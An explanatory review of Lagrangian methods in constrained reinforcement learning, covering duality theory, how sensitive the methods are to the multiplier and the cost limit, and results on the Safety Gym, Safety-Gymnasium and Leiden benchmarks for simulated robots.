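# Sensitivity of Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning to cost limits, cost scaling and infeasible limits

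## Cost limits and Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to an end. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems a neural network usually computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the average total reward per episode.

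Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost. A cost of 1 might mark a step in which a robot touches a fragile object or stands in a danger zone. The episode cost is the total cost an agent incurs in an episode, on average, and the designer sets a cost limit, written d, that it must not exceed. The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and one or more costs with their limits. With J_R(π) for the return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its episode cost, the problem reads:

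maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A limit is feasible if at least one available policy meets it, and infeasible if none can.

Lagrangian methods are a popular approach to this problem. They subtract cost from reward with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises during training while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The designer can then state the limit as a count of events and let the algorithm set the weight of cost relative to reward. The outcome still depends heavily on the limit, the relative size of rewards and costs, and the multiplier's initial value. If the limit is infeasible, the multiplier keeps growing, and the agent may stop doing its task.

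In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the CMDP as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. They describe the cost limit as a hyperparameter, which a human picks before training. In their experiments each unsafe step costs 1 and the episode cost is a plain sum, so a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. Much of the theory uses discounted sums instead, in which a reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. The logic is the same in both settings, but a limit of 25 is much looser on a discounted sum over a long episode.

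### Fixed weights and adjustable ones

A designer could drop the constraint and subtract a fixed multiple of cost from reward, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right multiple from the desired level of safety before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) showed that the same penalty weight can work on one task and fail on others. They trained simulated robots to move forward while keeping average motor torque under 25% of the maximum, and tried several fixed weights on torque. A weight of 0.1 cut the half-cheetah's reward from 2,989.5 with no penalty to −0.4, so it effectively didn't run. At the same weight, the four-legged Ant met the limit comfortably and lost less than a quarter of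 its reward, which fell from 1,313.1 to 1,012.2, but the Humanoid stayed above the limit at 28.5%. With a self-adjusting weight, the half-cheetah ran and got a reward of 1,547.1, with torque slightly over the limit at 26.7%.

The function behind such methods is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The method looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises that maximum. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc in place of the reward r, where c is the cost of the step. Any standard algorithm can therefore be used. Ray and colleagues combined the Lagrangian with TRPO and PPO to produce TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

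TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) uses recent episodes to estimate how changes to the policy would affect the return, and makes the change with the best estimate. It considers only changes that keep the new action probabilities close to the old ones, because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also limits policy changes, but with less computation. Its training objective stops improving once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%, which discourages large policy changes based on a single batch of data.

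Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The agent runs some episodes, the algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, and then λ moves by the plain gradient update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size and J_C − d is the violation. The derivative of the Lagrangian L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a gradient descent step on L adds a multiple of the violation to λ. The floor at zero is needed because a negative multiplier would reward cost. The convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues requires the multiplier to change on a slower timescale than the policy, with the ratio of the two step sizes shrinking to zero, so that the policy has effectively converged for one value of λ before λ changes. Practical code uses constant step sizes and only approximates this. The more elaborate PID update also responds to the violation's current size and its rate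 of change.

### Three behaviours and a curve

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose a robot has three behaviours and may choose among them at random at the start of each episode:

| Behaviour | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 50 |
| Careful | 6 | 10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 5 |

Standing still has a nonzero cost because moving objects sometimes bump into the robot. At a limit of 25, the best plan is to drive fast in 37.5% of episodes and carefully in the rest. The average episode cost is then 0.375 × 50 + 0.625 × 10 = 25, and the return is 7.5. At a limit of 8, the best plan is to drive carefully in 60% of episodes and stand still in the rest, for a return of 3.6. A limit of 4 is infeasible because every behaviour has a cost of at least 5.

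The return-cost curve plots the best return for each possible limit. In this example, it starts at a limit of 5 with a return of 0 and rises in a straight line to a return of 6 at a limit of 10, a slope of 1.2. It then rises with a slope of 0.1 to a return of 10 at a limit of 50 and stays flat beyond that. The optimal multiplier λ* equals the slope of the curve at the chosen limit, so it is 0.1 at the limit of 25 and 1.2 at the limit of 8.

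### Zero duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, the largest value of L is at least the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy has a cost of at most d and so incurs no net penalty. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the return achievable within the limit. Minimising over λ gives the lowest such bound, at λ*. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best feasible return.

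At the limit of 25, L equals 10 − 25λ for fast, 6 + 15λ for careful and 20λ for standing still. The largest of the three is 10 at λ = 0 and 9 at λ = 0.2, and it reaches its minimum of 7.5 at λ = 0.1. This minimum equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. Without random mixing, the best single behaviour within the limit is careful, with a return of 6. The minimum is still 7.5, so the gap is 1.5.

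Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy has costs strictly below every limit (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any stochastic policy. Return is not a concave function of the policy, so the usual theorems of convex optimisation do not apply. Their proof instead uses the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are exactly the average of theirs. Return and episode cost are both linear in these shares, so the third policy has their average return and average cost. The return-cost curve therefore never bends upwards.

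A neural network cannot represent every policy. For networks that can come within a small error ε of any policy, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a factor times ε/(1 − γ). That factor includes the optimal Lagrange multiplier of a slightly tightened version of the problem. If the original limit is close to the lowest achievable cost, even a slight tightening can make the problem infeasible, and the bound is then infinite. They also acknowledge that most networks in use are not this flexible, since they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action. Such a network has trouble splitting its probability between two very different actions, which mixing can require.

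Their own test used a grid world with two bridges. The short route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the maximisation over policies exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap fell to almost zero. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, and with a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent failed to learn the task.

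### The multiplier as a slope

Write R(d) for the best return at limit d. Zero duality gap means that at λ* no policy can push the Lagrangian above R(d):

J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ R(d) for every policy π

Now take the best policy for some other limit d′. Its return is R(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that passes through the curve's point at d, and the curve never rises above it. The line is therefore tangent to the return-cost curve at d, so λ* is the curve's slope at the limit. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves this for CMDPs with several constraints, and also proves that the curve is concave and never falls as a limit loosens. Economists and engineers call this slope a shadow price, and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning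 for Robotics* (2026) describes it as the rate at which the best objective value changes with the constraint level.

In the example, loosening the limit from 25 to 26 raises the best return by 0.1, while loosening it from 8 to 9 raises the best return by 1.2, twelve times as much. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measure how restrictive a cost limit is by this slope, the gain in best return per unit of additional permitted cost, rather than by the limit's numerical value. That is the right choice because you can't tell from the limit's value alone how much return the constraint takes away.

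The slope also explains why λ* is hard to know in advance. Finding λ* requires knowing the curve near d, and each point on the curve requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights by hand "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

The multiplier's starting value can also matter, because its distance from λ* affects how many updates may be needed. An idealised version of the method, in which the policy is nearly optimal for each λ, provably needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) multiplier updates, where λ₀ is the starting value, η is the step size and ε is the accuracy wanted. Starting from zero with the same step size and accuracy, this bound is 144 times larger for the limit of 8 than for the limit of 25, because λ* is twelve times larger. Actual training may need far fewer updates than this upper bound.

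### A bound that fails near the edge

There is one way to say something about λ* without knowing the whole curve. Suppose the designer has a policy π̄ that is strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is below d. Putting it into the inequality at the start of the derivation above gives J_R(π̄) + λ*(d − J_C(π̄)) ≤ R(d), and therefore

λ* ≤ (R(d) − J_R(π̄)) / (d − J_C(π̄))

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give this result for constraints that set a minimum on a useful quantity. For limits on cost, the signs are reversed. If a safe policy gives up only a little return and stays well under the limit, the optimal Lagrange multiplier cannot be very large.

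The tightness of the bound depends on the policy used to compute it. At the limit of 25, standing still gives 7.5/20 = 0.375, nearly four times the true value, while careful driving gives (7.5 − 6)/(25 − 10) = 0.1, which is exact. At the limit of 8, only standing still has a cost strictly below the limit, and its bound of 3.6/3 = 1.2 is also exact.

These calculations use R(d), though, which nobody knows before training. A designer may know the highest return any policy could earn, which is 10 in the example. With standing still as the safe policy, the usable bound becomes 10/(d − 5). The denominator is now the slack, the gap between the limit and the lowest episode cost any policy can achieve. The bound is 0.5 at a limit of 25 and 3.3 at a limit of 8. It rises to 100 at 5.1 and 1,000 at 5.01, while the true multiplier is still 1.2 at both.

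Theoretical papers mostly use this cruder form. If every return lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the bound is one over the slack, as in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, as in Ding and colleagues' setting, discounted returns can reach 100, so the bound is 100 times looser.

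This matters because a bound on λ* is a natural choice for a cap on the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues, for example, keep λ between zero and a maximum value. A cap below λ* leaves the penalty too weak to hold the agent to the limit, while a cap of 1,000 lets λ grow far too large when the right value is 1.2. At a limit of exactly 5, the slack is zero and standing still is the only feasible behaviour. Every multiplier from 1.2 upwards is then optimal, so the theory gives no upper bound.

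### Small changes that flip the behaviour

Knowing λ* does not settle the matter either. An agent with a fixed λ prefers the behaviour with the highest penalised return, J_R − λJ_C. Around the two critical values the scores in the example are:

| λ | Fast | Careful | Standing still | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5.5 | 5.1 | −0.45 | Fast |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.50 | Fast and careful tie |
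| 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.9 | −0.55 | Careful |
| 1.19 | −49.5 | −5.9 | −5.95 | Careful |
| 1.21 | −50.5 | −6.1 | −6.05 | Standing still |

Raising λ from 0.09 to 0.11 cuts the episode cost from 50 to 10, but raising it further to 1.19 changes nothing. No value of λ makes the agent prefer the mixture of fast and careful driving that is optimal under the limit of 25. At λ = 0.1, that mixture ties with pure fast driving, which breaks the limit, and with pure careful driving, which earns less return than the limit allows. The jumps in behaviour come from straight segments in the curve of return against cost, and behaviour stays the same between 0.1 and 1.2 because the curve has a sharp corner at a cost of 10. Real tasks need not be this abrupt, because on a smooth curve a small change in λ makes a small change in behaviour.

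*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on such ties. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored places and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place. When both multipliers equal 1, all policies tie, including useless ones. At any other setting, the preferred policies break a requirement. The agent therefore cannot determine the right policy from the optimal multipliers, even though they exist and the duality gap is zero.

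In this situation, the plain gradient update switches back and forth between the two behaviours. With the limit of 25, a step size of 0.001 and a starting multiplier of λ = 0.092, a robot that always adopts the preferred behaviour first goes fast. This exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises to 0.117. Careful driving is now preferred, and its cost is 15 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.102 and then to 0.087, and the robot goes fast again. After eight updates λ is back at 0.092. The robot has gone fast three times and carefully five times, for an average return of 7.5 and an average cost of 25, equal to the limit. But each individual policy had a cost of either 50 or 10.

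The guarantees in the literature also apply to averages. Ding and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return and the constraint violation, each averaged over all T updates, shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so four times the training halves the error. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general stop training at some update and keep the current policy. Choosing at random among all the stored policies would work in principle, but storing thousands of networks is rarely practical. They instead give the multiplier to the policy as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training ends.

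The policy also takes time to learn, and the multiplier keeps updating in the meantime. In a run of 400,000 rollouts on the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that one multiplier passed its critical value near update 382,000, but the policy switched only around update 390,000. The violation continued in between, and the multiplier climbed well past the point at which it should have reversed.

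If the step size is too large, even the average performance is suboptimal. With η = 0.1 in the three-behaviour example and λ starting at 0, one update after fast driving raises λ to 2.5, past the range in which the robot prefers to drive carefully. The robot stands still, and λ drops to 0.5. It then drives carefully for one round. The next update would take λ to −1, but the floor holds it at 0 and fast driving returns. Over this three-round cycle, the average cost is 21.7 and the average return is 5.3, compared with the 7.5 available. Because the floor discards part of the reduction in λ from staying under the limit, the robot stands still in a third of its episodes, although the limit doesn't require it to.

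## Safety Gym: one cost limit for eighteen tasks

Researchers who train neural networks usually have to pick a cost limit without seeing the return-cost curve. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2019 when they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. They set the limit to 25 on every task, and much of the field still uses that value.

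### Robots, tasks and unsafe steps

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can do any task. Each robot has three tasks: Goal (reach a series of target positions), Button (press whichever button is lit) and Push (move a box into a target area).

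Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The eighteen constrained tasks are those at levels 1 and 2. Depending on the task, the robot has to avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, or the wrong buttons. The simulator rearranges the layout for each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

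Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, so taking 25 steps to cross one hazard adds the same cost as 25 separate one-step collisions. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the limit of 25 allows at most 2.5% of steps to be unsafe on average.

In Safety Gym, the designer sets the cost limit, and Ray and colleagues give no reason for choosing 25. They argue for limits in general because safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is true of many engineering standards, but no such standard exists for how many simulated vases a robot may touch.

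### Results relative to unconstrained PPO

Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a variant of TRPO that recomputes the penalty on cost at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the last one. They ran each algorithm on each task with three random seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo.

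Returns and costs differ in scale between tasks, so the averages use ratios to unconstrained PPO. The normalised return is the agent's return divided by PPO's. The normalised violation is

max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25)

A value of 0 means the agent met the limit, and 1 means it overshot by as much as PPO did. If PPO's episode cost is 125, a violation of 0.02 corresponds to a cost of 27. Values are floored at zero, so an agent with a cost of 2 scores the same as one at the limit of 25, and the measure doesn't show how far below the limit an agent stays.

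| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian return | Violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | Violation | CPO return | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eighteen | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.565 | 0.014 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
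| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit everywhere, but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. On level 2 they kept about an eighth to a seventh, and with Doggo they earned almost no return.

CPO, by contrast, kept most of the return but went far over the limit. With Doggo it overshot by slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates and note that it contradicts the 2017 paper, led by Achiam, that introduced the method. CPO's high return does not count in its favour, because the benchmark ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and CPO was in effect operating under a much looser limit than the others.

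The benchmark also reports the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 0.245 times that of PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.265 times that of PPO. Ray and colleagues prefer this measure because it counts every unsafe step, but they concede that a run with large swings in cost, as with the robot that alternates between fast and careful driving, can have the same rate as a steady one.

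### Mild in one task, severe in another

In the 2019 learning curves, the cost axis runs to about 80 for Point in the level-1 Goal task, to 250 for Point in the level-2 Goal task, and to 300 for Car in both Button tasks. A limit of 25 therefore requires a much larger cost reduction in some tasks than in others.

Exact figures are available for a successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which rebuilt the tasks on newer software and added others, including Velocity tasks in which a robot should run fast but stay below a speed limit. It also adjusted the Point and Car models, so its numbers are not exactly comparable with the 2019 results. All constrained runs below had a cost limit of 25.

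| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | Cut needed | PPO-Lagrangian return (cost) | TRPO-Lagrangian return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 26.3 | 48 | 48% | 12.5 (37.6) | 19.0 (22.9) |
| Doggo, Goal 1 | 43.1 | 57 | 56% | 2.0 (0.0) | 7.9 (17.3) |
| Car, Goal 1 | 32.6 | 59 | 58% | 14.6 (9.8) | 27.5 (27.3) |
| Car, Goal 2 | 31.6 | 216 | 88% | 0.6 (16.8) | 3.3 (47.2) |
| Car, Button 1 | 15.7 | 399 | 94% | 0.1 (11.9) | −0.7 (26.9) |
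| Humanoid, Velocity | 9,118 | 960 | 97% | 6,587 (19.0) | 6,552 (59.9) |

With the Car robot, moving from level 1 to level 2 of the Goal task barely changes unconstrained PPO's return but nearly quadruples its cost, because an agent that ignores cost can drive through the extra hazards. The constrained agents' returns collapse.

The size of the cut in cost is still a poor guide to how much return the limit takes away. The Humanoid needed the largest cut in the table, but PPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of its return, because a runner can slow to just under the speed limit and lose only the extra speed. A robot crossing a room full of gremlins can't adjust so easily. The loss depends on the shape of the return-cost curve between the unconstrained cost and the limit of 25.

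### Strict limit, hard robot or poor tuning

Ray and colleagues never varied the cost limit, so a low return in their results could come from a strict limit, a robot that is hard to control, or badly set training parameters. Comparing runs can narrow down the cause a little.

How much return an agent keeps under the limit depends on the robot. In the level-1 Goal task, Doggo and Car had almost the same unconstrained cost, so the limit of 25 required about the same cut for both. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 84% of the return with Car and 18% with Doggo. Doggo's high unconstrained returns show that it can learn to walk, and it can also do so under this limit. In another of Ji and colleagues' tasks, which rewards running around a circle without crossing a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian kept 77% of Doggo's return while cutting its cost from 829 to 11.5. Doggo struggles to learn to walk and avoid scattered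 obstacles at the same time.

For Doggo in the Goal task, the limit alone cannot explain why PPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of only 2.0 and a cost of zero. Suppose a designer ran the unconstrained PPO policy in 44% of episodes, chosen at random, and the PPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest. The average cost would be 0.44 × 57 ≈ 25, which meets the limit, and the average return would be about 0.44 × 43.1 + 0.56 × 2.0 ≈ 20. The return-cost curve at 25 is therefore at least that high, allowing for noise in the evaluations. None of the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested reached a return of 20; the best, CPO, reached 12.7. The mixture satisfies the constraint as written, although few people would want a robot that behaves recklessly in 44% of episodes.

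The same calculation is of little use for Car in the level-1 Button task, where the unconstrained cost is so high that the mixture could include PPO's policy in only about 3% of episodes. In the *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark results from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 0.33 on this task at a cost of 55.5. A version of PPO that ends the episode once the cost reaches the limit earned 4.47 at a cost of 25, and unconstrained PPO earned 17.5. Ending an episode also prevents later collisions with moving objects, so the comparison somewhat favors the early-ending version. It still suggests that an agent limited to 25 unsafe steps can earn more reward than PPO-Lagrangian did.

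Tuning and code also affect results. Ray and colleagues set the training parameters by hand and caution that their results do not indicate the best each class of algorithm can do. On the same Point robot tasks with the same limits, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.348 and TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.565. Returns can vary this much even between implementations of a single algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian on Point's level-1 Goal task, with a cost limit of 25. All three stayed within the limit on average, but their returns were 0.72, 0.65 and 0.33 times PPO's.

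A strict limit probably accounts for part of the drop on level 2, but runs at a single limit can't show how much. Measuring that requires training at several limits with everything else fixed, as Spoor and colleagues later did.

### How 25 became the default

Later software libraries applied the limit of 25 to tasks it had never been tried on. Ji and colleagues used it for every constrained algorithm in their library, SafePO, on both the old tasks and new ones, where unconstrained costs run as high as 960. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation sets the limit to 25 in its sample code and also takes its training lengths from Safety Gym. OmniSafe ran its on-policy comparisons at 25, and OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives the same limit for methods that learn from stored experience. Researchers who use these libraries and want to compare their results with the published tables have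 good reason to keep the limit at 25.

Papers from 2026 also use a limit of 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) sets it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for its own method and all but one of the constrained methods in its comparison. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the benchmark's "native cost limit", although the original designers deliberately left the limit out. Its method needs a limit per step, so it multiplies 25 by 1 − γ. At the common value γ = 0.99, this gives 0.25, ten times the 0.025 per step that a limit of 25 meant in 2019.

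In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a default cost limit of 25 for simulated car racing, again with 1,000 steps per episode. On the two tracks with obstacles, unconstrained PPO had costs of 217 and 269 but returns of only 1.6 and 1.3, because the task's reward was too sparse for it to learn from. Standard constrained methods such as PPO-Lagrangian had returns below 1, but a cost limit could have lowered returns only slightly, since they were already low without one.

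Some libraries and papers use limits other than 25. The PPO-Lagrangian agent in FSRL, another library, defaults to a limit of 10. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for all the methods it compares against, because its own method is meant to avoid unsafe steps almost entirely. Spoor and colleagues object that researchers often pick an arbitrary limit without considering how restrictive it is, and they recommend different limits for different tasks.

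*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also sets limits task by task, but it tests a uniform limit of 20 for comparison. Under that limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 23.5 in Goal but only 2.6 in Button and 1.8 in Push, with costs close to 20 in all three. The paper describes the Button and Push results as a collapse caused by the uniform limit. That is plausible for Button, where unconstrained agents in other studies earn 15 or more. The Push result is weaker evidence, because Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO earned only about 1 in Push at level 1 with Point or Car.

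## The Leiden experiments: return and cost at many multipliers and several limits

Spoor and colleagues at Leiden University trained agents at many multipliers and more than one limit, whereas Safety Gym used a single limit. They kept the other settings fixed. The first version of their study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), covers four tasks at the usual limit of 25. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight tasks with two limits for each.

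All eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. Four use the Point robot at level 1 (Goal, Button, Push and Circle). Circle rewards the robot for driving fast around a circle, with walls across part of it that the robot must not cross. The other four are Velocity tasks for Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (four legs). These simulated robots earn reward for running forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the speed limit is half the top speed of an unconstrained PPO agent, or 0.74 metres per second for Hopper and 3.21 for HalfCheetah. The cost limit sets how many steps per episode may exceed the speed limit.

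The same cost limit is nominally stricter in some of these tasks than in others. Safety-Gymnasium ends a Circle episode after 500 steps and a Goal episode after 1,000, so a limit of 25 allows 5% of steps to be unsafe in Circle and 2.5% in Goal.

### From multipliers to a curve

To measure a return-cost curve, Spoor and colleagues kept the multiplier constant throughout each training run. They tried 25 values from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. At each value they trained ten agents with different random seeds for 35 million steps each. They averaged the return and the episode cost over the last 5% of training, smoothed the averages, and plotted return against cost. Low multipliers give high cost and usually high return, while high multipliers give low cost and low return.

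One run takes about 23 core-hours, so the curve for a single task takes 5,750 core-hours, or 15 days on a 16-core machine. The whole study, with 2,480 runs, would take 148 days on the same machine. Few designers would use that much computation to choose one number before the actual training.

The measured curve shows only what PPO achieved with one set of training parameters, so the true return-cost curve must lie on or above it, apart from noise and smoothing errors.

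### Three shapes

In Circle, return rises steeply with cost up to a cost of about 20 and is nearly flat beyond it. The default limit of 25 is just above that point, so lowering it to 10 reduces return a lot, while raising it to 40 adds little. An algorithm that stays well below a limit of 25 therefore loses much more return than it would by staying equally far below a limit of 150, which makes it look worse in a benchmark table.

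Button's curve is close to a straight line, so each unsafe step that the designer rules out lowers return by about the same amount, whether the limit is strict or loose.

Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, much flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300. In theory, the true return-cost curve never bends upwards, so the agents in the middle must have earned less than they could have. The study's results give a rough estimate of the shortfall. With a limit of 25, agents using the plain gradient update had a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5. Agents with a fixed multiplier meant for a limit of 400 had a return of 1,980 at a cost of 428.9. Running the second group's policies in 82% of episodes and the first group's in the rest would give a return of about 1,927 at a cost of about 358. Agents trained with the plain gradient update at a limit of 400 had the same cost but a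 return of only 1,683.

The slope works well as a measure of restrictiveness within one task. Spoor and colleagues also compare slopes between tasks, and conclude that the Velocity tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their curves are generally steeper. That comparison is weaker because the slope depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the curve ten times steeper without changing what the robot should do. Comparing percentage losses can give the opposite ranking. With the plain gradient update, Walker2d lost 8% of its return when the limit fell from 400 to 25, while the Point robot lost 71% in Goal when the limit fell from 25 to 10.

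Two other benchmarks varied the cost limit, but only for PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a set of tasks that runs on graphics processors. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, as one would expect if the return levels off at looser limits. Tighter limits also led to lower reward in *HASARD* (2025), where agents play a first-person video game from its images. Neither benchmark tested enough limits to show the shape of the curve.

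### Two limits and three ways to set the multiplier

Spoor and colleagues then compared three methods. In the first, they read off the multiplier at which the smoothed cost crosses the limit and trained new agents with the multiplier fixed at that value. The other two methods start the multiplier at 1 and adjust it during training, one with the plain gradient update and the other with the PID update. The limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the Velocity tasks.

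In Goal, the plain gradient update had a return of 22.83 at a limit of 25 but 6.62 at a limit of 10. The two limits differ by 15 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. None of the three methods kept its average cost within the limit of 25, so the study names no best method for that case. In Button, returns stayed near zero at a limit of 10, so a ranking of methods there mostly reflects noise. The same is true of the four methods that *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compared in Button and Push at its uniform limit of 20.

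On the Velocity tasks, the ranking of methods changes with the limit. Each cell gives the average return, with the average episode cost in brackets. The last column gives the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Plain gradient update | PID update | Best within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) | Plain gradient |
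| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) | Plain gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) | Plain gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
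| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) | Plain gradient |

The best method changes with the limit in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and only Walker2d has the same best method at both limits. Each of the three methods is best for at least one task and limit.

### What a single limit hides

The October 2025 version of the study compared the plain gradient update with fixed multipliers on the four navigation tasks, at a limit of 25. The update matched the best fixed multiplier in Circle and Goal and beat it in Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues concluded that automatic updates can match and sometimes exceed the best fixed multiplier's performance, because the two methods learn along very different paths. In the revision, which added more tasks and a second limit, no method was consistently best. In HalfCheetah, for example, the plain gradient update had the lowest return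 of the three methods at both limits.

Some winners also depend on small differences in cost. In Walker2d at a limit of 25, the PID update had a slightly higher return than the winner, but its cost was 4.8 over the limit. That cost had a standard deviation of 12.7 across the ten seeds, so the standard error of its mean is about 4, and another ten runs could have met the limit and changed the winner. In the same task at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had a return 934 higher than the winner's, but its cost was less than 3% over the limit, and the same agents would have come first at a limit of 411.

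In Ant, the comparison at a limit of 400 mainly shows which method had the least trouble learning. Agents trained with the PID update at a limit of 25 had a return of 3,332 and a cost of 18.6. They also meet the limit of 400, and their return is higher than that of either adaptive method trained at 400. A looser limit cannot lower the best achievable return, so the agents trained at 400 had found worse policies. Someone who saw only the results for 400 might blame their lower returns on the limit or the task.

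An algorithm that ignores cost can win if the limit is loose enough. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues give the win to the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. Over eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, unconstrained PPO won twice, as often as PPO-Lagrangian, although it met the limit in only 12% of cases, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian. In two of the level-1 tasks, PPO's cost was below 25 without any constraint, so the comparison there depended only on reward.

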